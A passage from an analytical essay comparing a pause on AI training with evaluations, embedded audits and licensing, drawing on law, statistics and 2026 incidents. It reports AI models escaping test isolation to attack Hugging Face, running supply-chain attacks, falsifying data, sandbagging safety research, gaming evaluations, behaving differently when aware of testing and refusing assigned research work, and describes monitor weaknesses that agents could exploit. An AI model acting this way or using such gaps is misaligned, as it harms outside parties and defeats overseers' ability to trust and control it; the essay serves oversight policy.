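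The Federal Constitutional Court still rejected part of the law. In 2002, under an earlier agreement to phase out nuclear power, each station had received a quota of electricity it could still produce. The new shutdown dates left the utility Vattenfall unable to use about 30% of its original quota. Its competitor RWE also lost a substantial amount, while two other companies could use all of their quotas. The court found this unreasonable because parliament had promised the quotas as compensation. It let parliament cancel, without payment, a further allowance granted in 2010, since the companies had done nothing to earn it. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion.

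A government could use this ruling to justify stopping AI training before any disaster. AI companies have received no such promise, so their claim to compensation would probably be weaker than Vattenfall's. That might change if a government licensed a company to train models for ten years and then imposed a pause in the third, because the company could argue that it had invested in reliance on the licence.

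### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make balancing more exact. His weight formula, which he set out in writings from the early 2000s, compares the principle that a measure restricts (1) with the principle that it serves (2):

W₁,₂ = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the first principle, and I₂ is how seriously omitting the measure would interfere with the second. Alexy scores each as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). W₁ and W₂ are the importance of the principles apart from the particular case. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the premises on each side, which he scores as certain (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). In a later version he divides each reliability term into an empirical and a normative part.

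If the result is above 1, the restricted principle outweighs the competing one and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is justified. If it is exactly 1, the principles weigh equally and the legislature may choose whether to adopt the measure.

For a pause, the restricted principle is the freedom of developers and the people who would use their products, and the other is the protection of life. Suppose that life has twice the abstract weight of that freedom, that the harm without a pause would be serious, and that the restriction itself is certain. The result then depends on how heavy the pause is and how reliable the case for it is:

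| Reliability of the case for the pause (R₂) | Pause as a serious restriction (4) | Pause as a moderate restriction (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (1) | 0.5: justified | 0.25: justified |
| Plausible (½) | 1: stalemate | 0.5: justified |
| Not evidently false (¼) | 2: disproportionate | 1: stalemate |

The table illustrates Alexy's second law of balancing, under which a measure that interferes more heavily with a right needs more certain premises. This counts against the pause, which is the heavier restriction. Plausible premises, or even weaker ones, are enough to justify an audit requirement, which is a light restriction. In this example, a ten-year halt to training would need a case that is more than plausible, but a six-month delay might not.

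The case for the pause also requires that a dangerous model is on its way, that audits are likely to miss it, and that a pause can stop it. If each claim were 70% likely and independent of the others, all three would hold only 34% of the time. Alexy's grades are not probabilities, and he does not ask anyone to multiply them in this way, but a case made of reasonable claims can still be weak as a whole.

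Supporters of a pause have two replies. First, the numerator also depends on uncertain premises. Developers would certainly have to stop training, but the loss of future medicines and economic growth is a forecast, so that part of the burden should be discounted too. Second, life is also a right, and German constitutional law obliges the state to protect it. If allowing a company to build a dangerous model counts as a serious interference with that right, Alexy's law requires the premises behind the permission to be certain as well, including the premise that the tests work. On this reading, his rule discounts both sides and no longer automatically favours the developers.

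The scores are judgements. On the basic scale, a fatal industrial accident and the extinction of humanity would both count as serious and score 4. Alexy allows a finer scale, but someone still has to decide how far apart those two harms should be. Evidence can do more to settle R₂. If researchers found that audits regularly let through models that later proved dangerous, the case for a pause could rise from plausible towards certain. If audits caught nearly all dangerous models, the case would weaken.

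## What evaluations have caught and missed

The weight that evaluations deserve in a courtroom or legislature depends on how often they catch dangerous models. The most direct way to measure this is to give testers a set of models, some known to be dangerous, without telling them which, and count how many of the dangerous ones they flag.

### How large a trial would have to be

If a test misses a share m of dangerous models, its chance of catching all of n such models is (1 − m)ⁿ. If m is 5%, the chance of a perfect score on 59 dangerous models is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Researchers who saw such a score could therefore conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the miss rate is under 5%. To show that it is under 10%, they would need 29 models, because 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%. If the test missed one model, they would need 93 models instead of 59 to show that the miss rate is under 5%.

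These numbers apply only if the models in the trial hide their dangers in the same ways as the models a regulator is worried about. Each case also has to be a different model. Running a test ten thousand times on one model measures that model precisely but counts as only one case when estimating the miss rate.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the systems that graded it in training, and to keep quiet about this. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, and the one that failed had less access to the model.

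If each team had the same chance of success, three successes among four teams are compatible with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%, at 95% confidence. A regulator who started by treating every success rate as equally likely would now expect such teams to succeed about two times in three, and would see a roughly 2% chance that they succeed at least 95% of the time.

The exercise shows that auditors can find a flaw nobody has described to them. But all four teams examined the same model, so the result is a poor guide to how they would do with a different one. The researchers had also planted the objective, and a bad objective that a model picked up by accident during training might be easier or harder to find.

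### Opposite results from two tests

In most published tests, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Testers put a new model in a tempting situation and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, before releasing Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

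OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the same model, describes the set-up. In a benchmark called ExploitGym, a model attacks a piece of flawed software and retrieves a "flag", a hidden string that proves it got in. For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI planted a second flag in the infrastructure running the test, such as an internal registry of software packages. Reaching the second flag took real effort, but much less than solving the assigned problem. That infrastructure was outside the task, so a well-behaved model would have left it alone however often it failed.

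In a simulation, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite ranking. It measured how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

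Both testers had switched off the protections against hacking, so safeguards don't explain the difference. But OpenAI's forbidden target was part of the test's own infrastructure, while AISI's was open-source software belonging to strangers. In AISI's scenario, internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk.

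The results also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. In AISI's earlier work on the same scenario, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left it unclear whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI's rates for a single model therefore range from 0.4% to 29.2%.

The system card reports several other comparisons of the two models, including one by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra. Most of OpenAI's results in the table are for the models at maximum reasoning effort.

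| What counted as misbehaviour | Tester | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an off-limits service to get the flag | OpenAI | 0% | 48% |
| Trying to get round a monitor that had blocked a command | OpenAI | 0% | 5% |
| Looking for a way past an access warning | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
| Following improper instructions left on a message board | OpenAI | 0% | 52% |
| Falsifying data labels in a research task | Apollo | 0.17% | 36% |
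| Completing a supply-chain attack on outside software | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Astra did better in every test but the last. A regulator who saw only the first five rows would reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had largely fixed the problem.

One explanation is that OpenAI's training taught Astra to leave nearby infrastructure alone, but not strangers' software. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to imitate its planted-flag test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general. Another explanation is that Astra attacked because it thought the internet in AISI's simulation was fake. Astra often considered this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes had good evidence for it. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results. If this explanation is right, 29.2% overstates how often Astra would attack on the real internet. But AISI notes that in earlier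 incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their task.

OpenAI wrote its test in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and AISI drew on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. Tests based on past incidents should be good at catching repeats of them, but AISI calls finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown an urgent and open technical question.

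### Rare behaviour needs many runs

Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Its result for Sol comes from 100 runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, and might have reported a rate of zero. At 0.17%, a model that did such a task a million times a year would falsify data about 1,700 times.

Apollo also did 20,000 control runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra produced no false labels. That many clean runs can rule out a false-label rate above roughly 0.015%, but only for that task with that explanation. Extra runs make a test more sensitive to rare behaviour only in the situations it covers.

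### What to do with a score when the model cheats

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest.

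Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure may understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

The choice of scoring rule could decide whether a conditional pause begins. Under an agreement to stop at a time horizon of 40 hours, Sol would be far below the threshold under one rule and far above it under the other two. Developers and regulators would have to agree on the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, each would have a reason to prefer the rule that gave the result it wanted.

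Models also often cheat on evaluations. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model's willingness to cheat is worth measuring in its own right, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to learn how their test was scored.

### Models that know they are being tested

Alignment tests assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked how far this holds for three of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5. They asked each model to act as a research assistant inside an AI company and help with work such as reducing another model's tendency to preserve itself. Each task gave the model opportunities to sabotage the research by doing it badly.

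The evaluations found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people checked a sample of them, and every one in the sample was a false alarm. But two of the Anthropic models often openly refused to do the work.

Souly and colleagues then measured evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. The lower rates may mean that the newer model is less suspicious, or only that its outputs mention suspicion less often.

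The researchers also asked the models directly to tell tests from real use. On ordinary coding tasks the models did little better than guessing, and the best of them was right 62% of the time. They could recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, however. The simulated surroundings were convincing, but the models could tell from the task itself, because companies probably don't yet give models such high-stakes work. Better simulation can't remove that clue, which would disappear only once models did the same kind of work in real use.

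Souly and colleagues concede that they might not catch a model willing to sabotage research, since it might act only when confident of getting away with it. Their result is good evidence against careless or habitual sabotage in the situations they tried, but very weak evidence about a model that waits for such an opportunity.

Apollo similarly concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because it had only three days for testing and the model often showed awareness of being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher effort settings and in 50.6% at maximum effort. The rate for GPT-5.5 at the first of these settings was 27.7%. Transformer adds that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate of awareness may be higher.

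The danger is that a model's awareness of being tested is not random. A model that recognised only the highest-stakes tests and behaved well in those would produce reassuring results where mistakes do the most harm, and testers could not correct those results by multiplying the rate they observed. If awareness instead hid half of a model's bad behaviour at random, testers could double the observed rate. Apollo's 0.17% would become 0.34%, which would hardly matter.

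Awareness of being tested does not always help a model. Forkast, a trade-news site, describes an Apollo test for sandbagging, apparently of GPT-5.6 Sol. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its strategy didn't work.

Replaying real work gives models fewer clues that they are being tested. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, far less than in Apollo's scenarios, but compared with only 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This is the best evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol in everyday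 work, though it covers only coding inside one company.

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that signs of test awareness increased again from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while scores on most alignment tests stayed about the same. He argues that equal scores from a more aware model mean that testers are losing ground. This is plausible, though OpenAI has no independent measure of how 6.2 Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

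### Deliberate failure

Sandbagging is a bigger problem for tests of ability than for the tests for bad behaviour discussed so far, because deliberate failure looks the same as real inability.

In the most direct test of its monitors that it has published, OpenAI told Astra to misbehave, removed the instruction from the record and checked whether a monitoring system noticed. A monitor that could read both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught every attack on the planted service. The same kind of monitor also caught Astra every time it worked secretly on mathematics problems hard enough to need written reasoning.

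OpenAI warned, however, that it would probably miss covert sandbagging, based on tests in which it told Astra to underperform without getting caught. Evaluations therefore seem good at catching conspicuous acts and poor at catching quiet ones. The tests show what Astra can do when told to underperform, but not that it would do so unprompted.

In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had underperformed on safety research. It met about 10% of the rubric items, against about 16% in the comparison. A gap that small is easy to miss because a researcher would need about 490 independent rubric items under each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 10% and 16%. The number would be higher in practice, since items from the same task tend to go right or wrong together.

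Before Astra's release, AISI ran its own test for sabotage of safety research and found no instances. A related failure came to light after release. This is the closest thing in the public record to a documented miss, but the comparison is imperfect because the tasks were different and the later failure was a small drop in quality, which is much subtler than sabotage. AISI had also warned that it tested only a narrow range of behaviour.

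Results for GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biology are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI's tests found very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model noticed some of the tests and did worse on them, consciously or not. The tests may also measure different skills, as Mougan and colleagues found with tests of hacking. Nobody can yet tell from the scores which explanation is right, which is a reason to discount a low score.

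### Dangerous abilities found before release

Evaluations have worked best for testing hacking ability. One successful attack shows that a model can carry it out, whatever its reasoning, and testers can check the result.

Shortly before Astra's launch, OpenAI set out when its framework puts a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Expert testers found that Astra, without its production safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code inside hardened web browsers. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

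In response to this finding, OpenAI made the launched version refuse advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of an attack. Internally, OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions, monitored all use of the model with tools, and paused work that didn't meet the new controls until it did. A test found a dangerous ability and the developer limited access before release, as supporters of evaluations say should happen. But the test did not stop the release, and the limits depend on safeguards that also need testing.

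A finding that a model lacked a capability has also held up. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI concluded that the model could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. AISI later gave Sol a much harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Sol failed every time.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps and, unlike in its earlier ranges, left no deliberate way in. Models had to take control of the research department's Windows systems without login details or hints. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

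If a model succeeds in all twelve of its test runs, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 78% of the time in these conditions. A dozen runs can give them strong evidence that one model is dangerous, but they need to try a test on dozens of dangerous models to get strong evidence that it catches danger.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. By the time AISI published the result in December, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for about three months. OpenAI had already rated the model Critical, so AISI's result confirmed a danger the company knew about. But if the people who built the test misjudged the next models this badly, a stopping line based on similar forecasts could also come too late.

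The result may exaggerate the danger in some ways. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to put behind other machines. No security staff were watching, one of Windows' main protections was off, and the network had none of the cloud services that most companies use. The result may also understate the danger, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have helped the models. Help Net Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which suggests that an evaluation can be useful to defenders even when it doesn't stop anything.

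Another outside tester, the security firm Irregular, found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the successful attacks did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Irregular may have used tougher targets than OpenAI and AISI, or it may have got less out of the model. The second possibility is the problem Barnett and Thiergart described, that a model's failure on a test sets no upper limit on its ability. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular alone, it might have placed Astra below the Critical level.

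### Harm caused by the tests themselves

To measure the worst a model can do, testers often weaken its safeguards and give it something to attack, a practice that led to a real attack in July 2026.

OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. The most important was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in their shared infrastructure and gained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

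METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying more to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure how well models could hack. It had no test for what a large group of them might do together, though it has since begun to build some. In the planted-flag test, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% of Astra's.

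Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which its models had reached the working systems of outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. A misconfiguration had left a supplier's test environment connected to the open internet. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package published by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The incidents occurred in about one in every 47,000 runs, but the earliest dated from April, and Anthropic did not disclose them until the end of July.

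AISI had its own incident later that month. According to a passage of its report quoted by Willison, AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some aimed at real people. OpenAI says two of the 19 involved Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to help with a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

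The damage from all these incidents was small compared with the catastrophes that evaluations are meant to prevent. It is still part of the residual risk of relying on testing, and it will grow if each generation of models is better at escaping. A pause on training would avoid tests of new models, but not tests of existing ones.

Testers can respond with stronger isolation, and in October AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. But isolation makes tests less realistic. AISI's supply-chain simulation was safe because its internet was fake, so nobody knows whether Astra would have attacked a real one.

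## What audits and licences add

An AI company's own agents work on its real systems every day and leave records, which are better evidence than any simulation can give. An auditor who can read those records doesn't need to build a convincing simulation.

In March 2026 METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the results of this first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The system monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. It also missed subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its work. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitor, even when it had been warned about the attack. All three flaws were in the software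 around the model, so no test of the model alone could have found them.

### What only an insider can see

Testers usually receive a model after its training ends. Developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, which can reveal things that the final version doesn't. While OpenAI was training its o3 model for greater ability, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A tester with only the finished model could have measured the final rate but would not have known which part of training caused the rise.

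A fall in visible misbehaviour can also be misleading. Halfway through training, a model's written reasoning may show that it is scheming, meaning it seems to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. If it later stops writing such thoughts down or learns to phrase them innocently, the final model would look better without being any safer. Apollo Research therefore proposes training-run assessments, in which outsiders examine the checkpoints, the training tasks and rewards, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo Research (2026) also wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Apollo is paid to do this kind of work, so it gains if companies accept the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the work.

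Auditors can also check what a company's own figures leave out. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its agents' internal activity, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking evaluations from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Even a tiny unmonitored share can include the most dangerous work, so an auditor will learn more by examining what went unmonitored than by checking the percentage.

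A monitor's warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Suppose monitors cover 90% of harmful acts and flag 80% of those they cover, and reviewers respond properly to 90% of the flags. The company would stop about 65% of harmful acts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648), although it could truthfully advertise a monitor that catches 80%. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the last stages of its process, in which software summarises the flags and people review them. Auditors who attend meetings can also see whether anyone listens when the safety team objects to a release.

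Their paper, which GovAI published in September, recommends that auditors start with three subjects: monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can access, and model alignment. Auditors would stay permanently, because a company changes its monitoring so often that a three-week review soon goes out of date. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and the developer could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings. They would take serious concerns to the board and, if that failed, eventually to a government body.

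Auditors who work inside a company can lose their independence. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating auditors and having colleagues outside the company review their findings. But new auditors would repeatedly have to learn complicated systems, and rotation needs more auditors than the field has.

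Access also doesn't solve the problem of models that hide their aims. Anthropic studied a model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that had learned to seek rewards. Its automated alignment evaluations detected no severe misalignment, yet the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An auditor with an employee's access would have had the same evaluations and might have trusted the results. So far, embedded auditors have been most useful for finding faults in a company's safeguards. There is much less evidence that they can detect a model that is deceiving its developer.

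### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that people can't trust. They planned to spend two days on site but made two further visits and spent six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity to examine. If they had split the transcripts and done nothing else on site for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each.

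They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, which cost about $400,000. According to Mother Jones, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that tools like these need evaluation themselves. An unproven audit that relies on AI to find misbehaviour by AI therefore also depends on an unproven detector.

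The transcripts omitted about 10% of the agents' activity, and in about 7% of transcripts agents had used tricks that could falsify the record of their own commands. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms.

Even so, three people worked out how the agents had coordinated and what they probably wanted, which nobody could have learned from outside the company. But they knew that an attack had happened and where to look, and an auditor trying to prevent the next one has neither advantage.

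A separate review of OpenAI's monitoring is better evidence on prevention. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, and the two organisations could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed from it.

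Small teams have thus found serious holes in both companies' monitoring within about three weeks. This is encouraging for audits, but it doesn't show how many holes the auditors missed. Companies could estimate that by having two teams work separately. If one team found ten holes, the other found eight, and four were on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. The teams would have found 14 between them and missed about six. The true number would be higher if some holes were hard for everyone to find, because both teams would tend to find the same easier ones and the estimate would be too low.

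### What the companies have agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for four organisations to work as embedded assessors. The table draws on the announcements quoted by Mowshowitz and on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, who may speak only to staff that OpenAI has authorised |
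| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

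Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can follow up on what employees tell it, such as that managers ignored a warning, but can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, such as from documents. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused.

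In September Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

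OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to other employees and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access covers the tools and models that matter most for checking the company's main safety claims.

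METR's three-week assessment at Anthropic was useful even though it covered only part of the monitoring system, so OpenAI is right that a narrow assessment can help. But a regulator comparing audits with a pause needs to know what the whole company is doing, and four studies of selected questions can't show that, however well the assessors do them.

Anthropic has gone further with one assessor, METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the removed text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk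 to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of a model's architecture (its basic design). Not seeing the architecture could matter. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure whether a new architecture gives a model more control over its written reasoning, because that would make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. METR might be able to measure the effect without seeing the design, but it would have more trouble explaining or predicting it.

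Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions, while those in the lowest tier need its permission. SecureBio started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Another assessor, Accenture's AI business Faculty, has closer commercial ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The first condition in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is that evaluators have no other significant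 business with the companies they assess. METR, a nonprofit, fits that condition much better than Accenture does.

### Who can stop a system

None of these assessors can halt a training run or block a release. If they find a danger, they can tell the company and, as far as their terms allow, the public. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the steps in the White House accord are voluntary, so the accord doesn't give assessors that power either.

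Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. A developer with a weak framework might still pass, because the auditor checks the company against the legal requirements. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, but it doesn't require an outside audit. AB 1405, a 2025 California proposal, was meant to create a state register in which AI auditors would have to enrol and to let people report misconduct by them. Such a register can exclude bad auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire good ones.

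The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to having independent external evaluators test their riskiest models unless they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The evaluators can't stop a model, but the Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and fine the company if it refuses.

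China has something closer to a licence. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. The assessment is mainly about content. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it isn't supposed to answer. Officials can measure that easily, whereas no one could write a similar list of questions for a model that might escape human control. The rule also covers only services offered to the public, so it doesn't stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

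Requiring a licence for training or release works like the rule that developers must stop when in doubt, because late reports and missing evidence count against the developer. Under an audit regime, a model stays in use until somebody finds a fault and has the power to act on it.

### Who pays the auditor

AI audits are too new to show whether auditors report honestly when a company chooses and pays them, but researchers have tested this with factory audits in Gujarat, in western India. The state required certain polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator, and each factory hired its own auditor.

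*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly selected 233 of 473 factories for a new system, assigned auditors to these factories at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other 240 factories kept the old system, and the researchers had independent measurements of their pollution too.

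Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys, when 59% actually did. The auditors therefore caught at most about one in eight of the factories over the limit. Many of their readings were just below the limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was complying. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the main problem had been their incentives, not their skill.

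AI companies choose who assesses them, which is the part of the old system that worked badly. The AI Evaluator Forum asks that payment never depend on an evaluator's findings, but even with a fixed fee, an auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A central fund, paid for by a levy on developers, would be easy to copy. Random assignment would be harder while only a few organisations can do the assessments. The experiment changed the assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much a government would lose by adopting only some of those changes.

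The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. Two technicians with the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney, so the regulator can tell when one of them is lying. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess claims including that training didn't give models a reason to subvert their developers. If another team disagreed after looking at the same records, nobody would have an instrument to settle it. Repeat checks could work much as they did in Gujarat for simpler facts, such as what share of agents' activity a monitor covers or whether a sandbox is connected to the internet.

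### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei has compared to a future AI licensing authority, can refuse to certify an aircraft. But it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process with new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

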